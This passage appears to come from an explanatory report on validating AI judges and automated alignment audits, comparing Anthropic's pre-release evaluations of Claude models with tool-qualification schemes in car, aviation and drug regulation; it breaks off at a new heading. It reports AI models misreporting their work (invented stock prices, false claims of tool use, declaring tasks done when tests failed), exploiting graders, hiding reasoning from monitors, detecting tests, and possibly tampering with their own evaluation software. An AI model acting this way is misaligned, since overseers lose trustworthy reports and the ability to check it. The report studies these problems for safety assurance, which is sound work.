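Some evidence comes from a fault that arose naturally. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one case, descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the prompt had given any plausible cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples and later found them. Someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. This is a strong check because people could read the faulty examples. But it is only one success, and there is no count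 of other descriptions that suggested the wrong cause.

### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the autoencoders' descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then test with other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety research that could be useful within 18 months and away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The new research includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words.

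One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, developers will have to rely more on internal activity, even if the tools for reading it improve slowly.

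Tools with substantial error rates can still be useful for deciding which parts of a model to investigate. A false description of the model's internal activity wastes an investigator's time but doesn't create a fault in the model. Using the same tool to show that a model has no hidden objective is much harder, because the tool finds nothing both when there is no such objective and when it misses one.

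A natural language autoencoder takes a lot of computation to run because it writes about 500 tokens to describe a single activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For longer transcripts, a developer has to choose which tokens to translate, and finding nothing suspicious in those doesn't rule out something suspicious in the rest.

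## Anthropic's use of Claude to evaluate Claude

Reading internal activity is only one part of the assessment Anthropic makes before releasing a model. The company publishes the results in a system card and sometimes in a separate risk report. A full assessment produces far more text than Anthropic's staff could read, so earlier Claude models do most of the reading and grading.

### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6

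The process is easiest to follow in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The main test looks for *misaligned behaviour*, which includes both helping people misuse the model and harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. It works as follows:

1. Researchers write several hundred short instructions, each describing a topic or situation of concern.
2. A Claude model acts as the investigator. For each instruction, it sets up the situation, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools that Opus 4.6 calls, and can rewind the conversation to try something else.
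3. A classifier screens the investigator's actions for anything needlessly unrealistic.
4. A Claude model grades the transcript on more than 20 measures, such as deceiving the user or refusing harmless requests.
5. Anthropic averages the grades and compares them with those of earlier models.

A "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.5, without the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests, did both the investigating and the grading. It investigated each model about 2,400 times, running each of roughly 770 instructions three times.

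Claude models also graded other evidence. The last row of the table comes from the *Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic published on the same model on 10 February.

| What Anthropic examined | Amount | Grader | What it graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated investigations | About 2,400 | Opus 4.5 (helpful-only) | More than 20 measures of behaviour |
| Coding tasks with hidden difficulties | More than 100 scenarios | Opus 4.5 | Six qualities, such as honesty and caution, from 1 to 10 |
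| Transcripts from training | Several hundred thousand | Sonnet 4.5 | How surprising or concerning the behaviour was |
| Tasks used in training | Nearly all of them | Opus 4.5 | Whether the task might encourage the model to seek power, from 0 to 100 |

People supplied other parts of the evidence. Opus 4.6 scored at about the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher, though some thought it could with powerful enough supporting software. An internal team reviewed the findings on dangerous capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety standard the release required.

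### What the grades can miss

The audit sent about 100,000 queries to the model, so a failure that occurs once in a million queries would have only about a 10% chance of appearing. Anthropic accepts that the audit is certain to miss some very rare failures.

The averages also mix frequency with severity. In Anthropic's example, one model gives detailed help with chemical weapons 25% of the time, and another always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both could get a similar middling grade for cooperating with misuse. An appendix to the system card has charts that separate frequency from severity.

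In the review of training transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 summarised the transcripts and then graded the summaries, so a problem left out of a summary couldn't affect the grade. If the summaries included 90% of serious problems and the grader noticed 90% of those, the review would catch only 81%. The review found a wide range of bad behaviour, such as invented stock prices and claims to have used tools that had failed. These findings show that it can detect such problems, but not how many it missed.

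The grading instructions also affect the comparison with earlier models. Users of those models could write the first words of an answer and have the model continue. The public interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow this, but the investigator could still do it, so Anthropic told the grader not to count the resulting behaviour against Opus 4.6 on many of the measures. The exception is sensible because ordinary users can't use this method, but it could hide a small decline. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 behaved about as well overall as Opus 4.5, and part of that result may come from the more lenient instructions.

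### Checks against known answers

Anthropic's description of the audit includes no rate of agreement between the grader and human readers, so outsiders can't use it to calculate the grader's sensitivity or specificity. The main check was whether the audit could identify models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. It did so with the help of a human reviewer, who had to examine the evidence because the grades alone didn't distinguish some dangerous models from ordinary ones that were merely unreliable.

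This is fairly good evidence for an automated audit combined with a human reviewer, but weaker evidence for the published averages, which come from the grader alone.

The grades for training tasks had no such check. Anthropic wanted to know whether any task was broad enough to reward a model for gaining power or influence. It had no exact definition to apply, so it gave Opus 4.5 the full training code and asked it to score each task. The highest score was 18 out of 100, excluding a small minority of tasks on which the grader failed to run. Anthropic mentions no task known to be dangerous for comparison, and a score of 18 is much less reassuring if such a task would score 25 rather than 90.

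Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) added a check in which people reviewed the highest-scoring tasks and found nothing concerning. Such a check can expose false alarms, but it can't reveal a dangerous task that received a low score. The human audit of jailbreak judges had the same limitation, because people read only the flagged answers.

A separate check looked for tasks that accidentally rewarded cheating. It found many faults, which Anthropic fixed, but it missed others, and the model trained on the tasks that contained them. Anthropic had not quantified how well this check works. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

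### Opus 4.6 and its own test infrastructure

Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6, through the company's programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure meant to measure it.

Anthropic considered the risk small for Opus 4.6 because models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It was monitoring this risk and developing ways to reduce it.

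Critics replied that the second reason is circular. Anthropic looked for bad goals using software that Opus 4.6 had worked on, so finding none can't fully rule out interference with that software. They also objected that Anthropic had not described any specific safeguard.

The criticism of the second reason seems right, but the first reason has support that doesn't depend on the software Opus 4.6 repaired. In the *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that people had used the similar Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of hidden goals. Its researchers had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose. Most of these models behaved badly in some settings but not others, or readily admitted to lying.

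Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible", and that none of its main claims was sufficient alone. It also cautioned that experience with one model can't show that all later models will be safe. In April, Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview, because the increase in capability was larger than between previous releases.

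Both of Anthropic's original reasons concern the model's goals, but a model can also damage a test by accident. For example, if a test kept crashing and Opus 4.6 changed the code so that crashed runs counted as passes, the reported failure rate would fall without any bad intent. Such accidents seem more likely than sabotage. In the review of training transcripts, Anthropic found cases where the model declared a programming task complete because some of the tests had passed, although these came from versions of Opus 4.6 still in training.

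A developer could look for such mistakes by running the repaired software on a model whose results it already knows. It could also ask someone who did not work on the repairs to review each change to the scoring code.

### Evaluators from the same family

Anthropic used its own models in much the same way for Claude Opus 4.8, a later release. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts and graded how well the new model followed Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview investigated the new model in an audit of about 2,600 sessions.

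Mythos Preview then reviewed a nearly final draft of the system card, with access to internal discussions about it. It judged the assessment mostly accurate and suggested improvements, including confirming that a claim about late training applied to the version Anthropic was releasing.

Critics objected that evaluators with similar training may agree because they share assumptions. If all three models had learned to treat a certain kind of misleading answer as acceptable, Opus 4.8 would give such answers, Opus 4.7 would grade them as harmless, and Mythos Preview would not flag the conclusion as wrong. The checks by Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview would then add almost no evidence.

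Outside testing partly addresses this problem. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, both examined Opus 4.8. Some of this work used Petri, the public version of Anthropic's audit software, on a smaller set of scenarios, so it was independent of Anthropic's staff but not entirely of its methods. Outside tests are also sometimes inconclusive. Apollo Research, another safety organisation, could not draw meaningful conclusions about Opus 4.6 because the model was so often aware of being tested.

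Tools that read a model's internal activity can also help. The review of training transcripts found that in about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. One tool that reads internal activity found signs of trying to exploit a grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes. Some of those cases may be harmless, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. But if the model never wrote the thought down, a better judge of the written text could not have detected it.

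Anthropic could also use judge models from other companies, which would help with errors specific to Claude. This would not remove all shared errors, because leading models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

### Preference for a model's own work

Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.7's grades might reflect that model's biases, so it tested whether a judge gives higher grades to work labeled as Claude's. It concluded that such favouritism did not greatly influence the results.

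This test measures the judge's reaction to a name, but a judge can also favour a familiar style or overlook a familiar mistake without knowing who wrote the text. In the following invented example, experts consider two texts equally good:

| Author of the text | Experts' grade | Judge's grade when the label is "Claude" | Judge's grade when the label is "another model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
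| Another model | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

The judge rates Claude's text one point higher than the other text, whatever the label. Changing the label changes the grade by only 0.1, so the test would find almost no favouritism. Only comparison with the experts' grades shows that the one-point difference is an error.

Language models used as judges tend to favour their own output, possibly because the same gaps in ability affect both their writing and their judging. A model that can't distinguish good research from weak research will probably produce weak research and then fail to identify what is missing. If so, hiding the author's name would not help. A developer would have to compare the judge's assessments with those of experts on the same answers, as RAND did with GPT-4.1.

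### Telling a judge what depends on its verdict

A judge might also become more lenient if it knows what will happen to the model it grades. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,520 answers to requests from three public benchmarks, including HarmBench. Each answer was clearly safe, borderline, a refusal or openly harmful. Three open models judged every answer as safe or unsafe.

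Each judge evaluated the same answers under four prompts. The first said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. Each of the others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would go to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgments (1,520 × 4 × 3).

Gupta and colleagues expected the last prompt to make the judges stricter, since approving a harmful model would then affect more people. Instead, all three additions made the judges more lenient on average on the two safety benchmarks. The share of answers judged unsafe fell by a reported average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the prompt. The largest drop on these two benchmarks was 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when DeepSeek-R1 judged borderline answers to HarmBench requests. On the third benchmark, which tests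 general quality, DeepSeek-V3's rate for borderline answers fell by as much as 12.5 points. DeepSeek-R1's fell by 30 points under one prompt, but that figure comes from only about ten answers.

The borderline answers show how much the effect varied. Each cell gives the change in points on HarmBench and then on WildGuard, a second safety benchmark:

| Judge | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to withdrawal | High scores lead to wide release |
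|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −6.0 / 0.0 | −5.3 / +2.0 | −4.0 / +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −7.1 / −1.5 | −2.3 / −6.5 | −9.8 / +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6.0 / −2.7 | −5.3 / −3.3 | −7.3 / −4.0 |

All nine changes on HarmBench were towards leniency, but only five were on WildGuard, where the combination with the largest drop on HarmBench became slightly stricter. The published averages also don't match the detailed results. Averaging the changes for all four kinds of answer on both benchmarks still gives a drop for every judge and prompt, but the drops are smaller than published, at 0.3 to 2.6 points.

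It is also uncertain whether the consequences caused the change. The three longer prompts also described the task as a safety evaluation and the first did not, although Gupta and colleagues attribute the change to the consequences on the grounds that nothing else differed. In Zhang's experiment with HarmBench, rewording alone caused large changes, so a fairer comparison would include a prompt of similar length that mentions the evaluation but no consequences.

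More leniency is not always an error. Qwen wrongly flagged 10.0% of the clearly safe HarmBench answers under the first prompt and only 7.3% under each of the others. But its detection rate on openly harmful answers fell from 96% to 92% under two of the prompts. The rate at which it flagged borderline answers changed the most, but those answers are ambiguous by design, so the correct rate is unclear.

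DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for words related to the consequences and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that people could not detect the bias by reading the reasoning. But a keyword search can miss a paraphrase. The search may also have failed, because its list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if neither appeared in thousands of passages about harmful requests. The detailed results cover only about 3,500 of these judgments.

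The experiment didn't include Claude, other leading commercial models or specialised safety classifiers. Even so, a developer can take the simple precaution of leaving any mention of consequences out of the judge's prompt. Gupta and colleagues suggest developing this kind of blind evaluation. The developer can also test whether mentioning consequences affects a particular judge by having it grade the same transcripts with and without that information.

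### From grades to a decision

Anthropic's claims about later models often depend on the same audit. The company described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far "on our automated behavioral audit". This wording is accurate, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about the model's behaviour in general.

Anthropic doesn't treat all simulated evidence alike. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it tested whether a helpful-only version could run a campaign to manipulate people. The score fell within the range for a higher level of concern, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. That caution is fair, and it should also apply to reassuring results from the behavioural audit, where the users are simulated too.

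The alignment assessment is one of four reasons that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The others are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, and the way it trained the models in question. An error in a Claude grader would affect the alignment assessment directly and the other three reasons less. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

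Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. They are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card includes a newer kind of measurement, in which an investigator examines each audit transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge saw a link between an internal state and a specific choice by the model.

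The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 for awareness of being tested was 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An error in the internal tools, in the investigator's choice of what to examine or in the judge's view of what counts as a link could change these percentages.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the figures don't show how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or might only add a remark about the unusual situation. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had given a rough estimate, based on experiments with the model's internal activity. It believed that a version much less aware of being tested would behave only slightly worse than the audit suggested. According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card offers little or no estimate of this kind.

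People still have to turn the grades into a decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's judgments about whether a new model crosses a risk threshold as "a function of vibes". In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have risen moderately, and decides whether the change is large enough to matter. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but he disagrees with Anthropic's decision on the automation of AI research.

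He accepts Anthropic's conclusion on biological risks but asks what higher result would have changed it. If Anthropic stated that threshold before the tests, readers could work out how large a grading error would have changed the decision.

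## Qualification of software tools in cars, aircraft and medicine

Engineers in older industries must decide how far to trust a tool before they rely on its results. Most of their tools are ordinary programs, such as a *compiler*, which translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program, and a faulty code checker can miss a programmer's error. Safety standards therefore require evidence about the tools as well as the product, and engineers call the process of gathering this evidence *tool qualification*.

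### How the car standard classifies a tool

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers software tools in part 8, clause 11. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) explains the procedure. Bagnara is a professor at the University of Parma and chief technology officer of a company that sells a code checker.

Engineers first classify each use of a tool in two ways. The *tool impact* is TI1 if the tool can neither introduce an error nor miss one, and TI2 if it can do either. The *tool error detection* class describes how likely it is that something else in the process will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes. The two together give the *tool confidence level*, or TCL:

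| | High confidence of catching the tool's mistakes (TD1) | Medium confidence (TD2) | Low or unknown confidence (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool can't introduce or miss errors (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Tool can introduce or miss errors (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A higher tool confidence level (TCL) means that a tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more trust, so the name is a little misleading. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

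At the other levels, the evidence required also depends on the danger posed by the part of the car under development. ISO 26262 expresses this danger as an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard gives four ways to qualify a tool. For TCL3 at ASIL C or D, it highly recommends validating the tool by testing it or developing the tool under a safety standard. It less strongly recommends using a record of past use or assessing how the supplier developed the tool.

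Engineers can often avoid qualifying a tool by adding checks elsewhere. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues describe this in *ISO 26262 - Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, using a set of 37 tools for car software. Eleven were initially at TCL2 or TCL3. After the team added checks, many as simple as having someone inspect a log file, only one still needed qualification. Some of the team work at Validas, which developed the analysis software, so they had an interest in showing that it saves money.

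Engineers have to classify each use of a tool separately. If a compiler puts a fault into the car's own software, a test will probably expose it, because the output won't match the expected values. But if the compiler puts a fault into the test program, the test may miss faults in the car's software. Anthropic faced a similar risk when Claude Opus 4.6 repaired the software used to evaluate it.

### A language-model judge at the strictest level

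A chatbot developer could borrow the scheme in ISO 26262, although the standard doesn't apply to chatbots. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 answers as harmful or harmless, people recheck a random 100 of the labels, and the developer will release the model if the rate of harmful answers is low enough. Suppose also that the harm is serious enough to correspond to ASIL D.

The judge can miss a harmful answer, so its impact is TI2. If it misses 20 and each has a 1% chance of being rechecked by people, they have about an 18% chance of finding at least one. Detection is therefore in the lowest class, TD3, and the judge is at TCL3.

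A developer could try to improve detection, as Slotosch and colleagues did. They suggest running a second, independently developed tool for the same purpose, but warn that the two may fail together if they share a component. Suppose one judge misses 20 of 100 harmful answers. If a second judge catches 80% of harmful answers and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both would miss only 4. If it catches only 30% of the answers the first judge missed, both would miss 14. The second case seems more realistic for language models, because the classifiers in the human audit of jailbreak tests were often wrong together.

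The developer could also restrict what the judge does, as HarmBench does by leaving copyright requests to a fixed program. Or the developer could mix known harmful answers into every run and count how many the judge flags. This wouldn't catch the judge's misses among the other answers, but it could show that the judge had stopped working as expected.

ISO 26262 defines the detection classes in words rather than numbers, so someone would have to decide whether catching 86 of 100 harmful answers counts as high, medium or low detection. If people rechecked all 10,000 answers, detection would be high and the judge would need no qualification, but using it would save no human labeling.

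### The four ways to qualify the judge

A record of past use is no longer valid once the tool changes in a way that matters. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), aviation rules let a company reuse a qualified tool without new work only if the version, the operating environment and the requirements all stay the same. After a change to the tool, the company has to analyse which parts of the earlier qualification are still valid. It also has to prove that a new context is equivalent to the old one.

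A developer who uses a judge through another company's interface may not know what changed in an update, and so can't do that analysis. Keeping a copy of an open model solves this problem, but its record of use may still be poor evidence. Usually nobody finds out when a judge passes a harmful answer, whereas a compiler failure often makes a program crash or give a wrong result that somebody notices. A judge could therefore have low sensitivity despite years of apparently successful use. Its accuracy can also fall as the subject models improve, even if nobody changes the judge.

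To evaluate the development process, an assessor would need to know what data the provider trained the model on, how it tested the model and how it dealt with faults. Providers of leading models publish only part of this information. Providers of open models release the parameters, but often not the training data. Full access would help less than it does with ordinary software, because an assessor can't trace a judge model's verdict on an answer to a line of code or a design decision.

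**Validation by testing** is the most promising option. Bagnara says that the tests must check the tool against its specification, in the user's own environment and with the exact configuration that the user will run. The configuration matters, he says, because the C programming language leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define, which allows more than 2^112 versions of the language. A code checker has to analyse the same version that the compiler translates, and changing a single compiler option can make the checker analyse the wrong one. Judges are also sensitive to configuration, as the rewording experiment on HarmBench showed.

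For a compiler, the language standard determines what each test program should do, but no comparable standard determines whether an answer about chemistry gives too much help, so people have to label the test cases. If a judge catches all of 59 harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is at least 95% on answers of that kind. To show a sensitivity of at least 99% with the same confidence, the judge would have to catch all of 299. If 1% of the subject model's answers are harmful, people would have to read about 5,900 randomly chosen answers to find 59 harmful ones, which is more than half of the 10,000 test answers that the judge was supposed to save them from reading.

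Labelling is more worthwhile if the developer can reuse the labels for many tests. Validation sets for conventional tools are large for the same reason. Bagnara estimates thousands of tests for a code checker and tens of thousands for a compiler, which a supplier can prepare once for all its customers. But each customer still has to run the tests in its own setting and take responsibility for the result. Bagnara dismisses claims that a tool is "certified" as marketing. A published benchmark score would not qualify a judge either.

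Engineers sometimes validate a tool with a smaller set of test cases. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) did this for a verification tool, on the grounds that a subset is enough to show that the tool is accurate. This is easier to defend for a program that follows fixed rules than for a machine-learning tool. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns that even thorough tests of a machine-learning classifier can miss defects that lie between the test cases.

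Safety standards for software development generally expect engineers to write detailed requirements and then show that the software meets them. A developer who only writes a prompt for someone else's model has no control over how that model was built. The developer of a specialised safety classifier has more control, but would need a standard written for machine learning.

### Aircraft tools

Aviation has a separate document for tools, DO-330, which engineers use with DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to replace, reduce or automate a required process and doesn't verify the tool's output. Qualification aims to ensure that the tool provides "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the process it replaces, according to a passage quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

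The qualification level depends on what the tool can do wrong and on how serious a software failure would be. Software at level A could cause a catastrophe if it failed, and software at level D could have only minor effects. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, summarises the levels in much this way, where TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What the tool can do wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
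|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output is part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company also uses its results to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the one check that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A judge could fall into any of these rows. If it only replaces human graders, it belongs in the last row. If the developer also cancels a planned test by outside experts because the judge's results look good, it moves to the middle row. If the developer uses the judge's grades to train the subject model, the judge's mistakes can become part of the product, as a compiler's can. For the most critical uses, the judge would then need TQL-1 instead of TQL-5.

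The aviation scheme is more lenient than the car standard towards tools that can only miss errors. In the car standard, a code checker and a compiler both have an impact of TI2, and the level then depends on the chance of catching their mistakes. Slotosch and colleagues note that the aviation levels don't depend on that chance. In aviation, verifying a tool's output can remove the need for qualification, but it doesn't change the level if qualification is still needed. Rechecking one label in a hundred would presumably not be enough to remove that need.

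"Confidence at least equivalent" is a useful standard for judges because it allows for human error. A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers might qualify as a replacement for human graders who miss 15%. To show this, the developer would have to measure both against more accurate labels, as RAND did with non-experts and GPT-4.1. Matching the graders wouldn't be enough if they were too inaccurate to support the safety claim.

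The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) explains that, under DO-330, a company may also have to qualify the tools it used to develop or check a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4. A tool that could insert an error into another tool needs the same level as that tool. The requirement doesn't apply where the company verifies the output, and it doesn't extend to tools at TQL-5. The chain of tools checking tools therefore ends either at a direct check or where the industry has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a developer validated a judge with a second judge, this rule would require either evidence about the second judge or a human check of its labels.

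### AI evidence for drug decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a scheme for evidence that comes from AI models. Drug companies would use it when a model produces information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
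2. Define the *context of use*, meaning the model's exact role and any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the risk that a wrong output will lead to a harmful decision.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The risk in step 3 has two parts. *Model influence* is the weight of the model's output compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision could be, whatever part the model played in it. The first two rows of the table are FDA's examples, and the other two apply its method to a judge:

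| Use of the model | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| A model checks the volume in every vial of an injected drug, and staff measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
| A judge's labels are the only evidence that a model won't help with biological weapons | High | High | High |
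| Experts also test the model themselves, and their results carry most of the weight | Low | High | Medium |

In the vial example, measuring a sample is enough to make the model's influence low. In the car scheme, which rates detection rather than influence, rechecking a sample of the judge's labels left detection in the lowest class. A sample can show whether a batch is acceptable overall, but it will usually miss a single underfilled vial. Likewise, rechecking a sample of a judge's labels helps support a claim about a rate but does little to support a claim that something never happens.

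The FDA recommends more evidence and stricter acceptance criteria when the risk is higher. Companies should test a model on data not used to develop it and give confidence intervals for its performance. A developer who has adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with human labels therefore needs new labeled examples for the final test.

FDA also wants companies to describe how they determined the correct answers for the test and how well that method performs. Studies of judges often leave this out and treat human labels as correct. Where a person works with the model, the company should test the two together. Anthropic did something similar in its audit, which relied on a human reviewer to identify deliberately sabotaged models.

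If the evidence is too weak, under step 7 a company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more thoroughly, add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or give up the proposed use. Adding other evidence is often the most practical option for a judge, since a developer can usually run some expert tests even if it can't make the judge more accurate. After changing the model, the company may have to repeat some of the steps, depending on how much the change affects performance.

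The guidance was still a draft in July 2026, and even the final version would not be binding. That month, FDA's drug centre added AI as a topic to its list of planned guidance, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have made the agency's plans less certain. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten broader principles for AI in drug development. They include a risk-based approach over the whole life of a product, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*.

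### Whether the older schemes fit learned tools

Some researchers think the older schemes need only an extension. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes adding criteria to the aviation scheme for the tools that manage training data and train models. DO-330 allows for this kind of change. A paper hosted by AdaCore, which sells programming tools, explains that DO-330 is independent of any one industry, so other fields can set their own criteria and use its qualification levels. FDA's draft also adapts its main concepts from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

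The opposing view is that these schemes depend on specifications, which learned tools lack. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that established methods for assuring safety-related software are "not applicable" to machine-learning components. Nobody can write complete rules for recognising a stop sign in an image, so developers use labelled examples instead. Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) also see fundamental incompatibilities between traditional aviation assurance and some aspects of machine learning, but they conclude that a low-criticality system can meet the existing objectives under certain assumptions.

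Both views seem partly right. Classifying a judge was easy in all three schemes, because the classification depends on how people use the tool, not on how it works inside. The difficulties arose in qualifying it. The report for the UK's nuclear regulator similarly concluded that the regulator's principles were sound but that the detailed guidance would need new interpretation for machine learning.

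Paterson and colleagues, who work at the University of York, offer a replacement for the missing part. Their method, called AMLAS, has six stages, and each one produces evidence for a safety case. They illustrate it with a system that recognises road signs. The table adapts the stages to a judge:

| AMLAS stage | What a developer could do for a judge |
|---|---|
| Scope | State which safety claim the labels will support and what could happen after a miss |
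| Requirements | Set a limit, such as a sensitivity of at least 95% on working instructions for a weapon |
| Data | Collect separate labeled answers for writing the prompt and for the final test, covering each kind of attack |
| Learning | Justify the choice of model and prompt, or the training of a safety classifier |
| Verification | Measure the judge on answers that nobody used in the earlier stages |
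| Deployment | Check that the whole test still works once the judge is part of it |

The requirements stage is useful because it makes the developer choose the limit before seeing the results. The deployment stage could have exposed the fault in the ordering agent's automatic check, which ignored the judge's notes.

The data stage has to supply most of the specification, which is harder for harm than for road signs. People rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a stop sign, but experts may disagree about a borderline answer on chemistry. Their labels then describe an inconsistent requirement that the judge can't fully satisfy. The learning stage is also awkward to apply, since the developer usually had no part in training the judge. Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS is mainly for conventional machine-learning components, such as image classifiers, and not for large language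 models. It therefore suits a safety classifier better than a general model with a prompt.

### Current guidance on AI judges

Most existing rules concern AI inside a product rather than AI that helps to check one, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes aviation guidance this way. The European aviation regulator, for example, classifies AI applications by how much authority the human user keeps. In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends existing safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It includes material on the tools developers use to build such systems, but it doesn't cover an AI judge that grades a chatbot.

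*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for cars, under which engineers must validate any machine-learning outputs they use in certification to a level that matches the ASIL. It also calls for experts to review every model-generated document before it becomes audit evidence. If the same requirement applied to judges, experts would again have to read every label.

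Guidance for general-purpose AI is broader. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits its signatories to rigorous model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A judge with unknown sensitivity would seem to fall short on internal validity, and results from a judge that its provider can change without notice would be hard to reproduce. In the United States, the standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Neither document provides a scheme for qualifying tools, as ISO 26262 and DO-330 do. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers automatic graders directly, but its minimum standard doesn't require validating them.

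## A safety case for a model's cyber abilities, and the weight of learned evidence

No standard specifies how much checking the tests of a leading AI model need, so the model's developer has to justify the tests in its safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed, often after their own disasters. The paper also cites critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work.

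### How the cyber case is built

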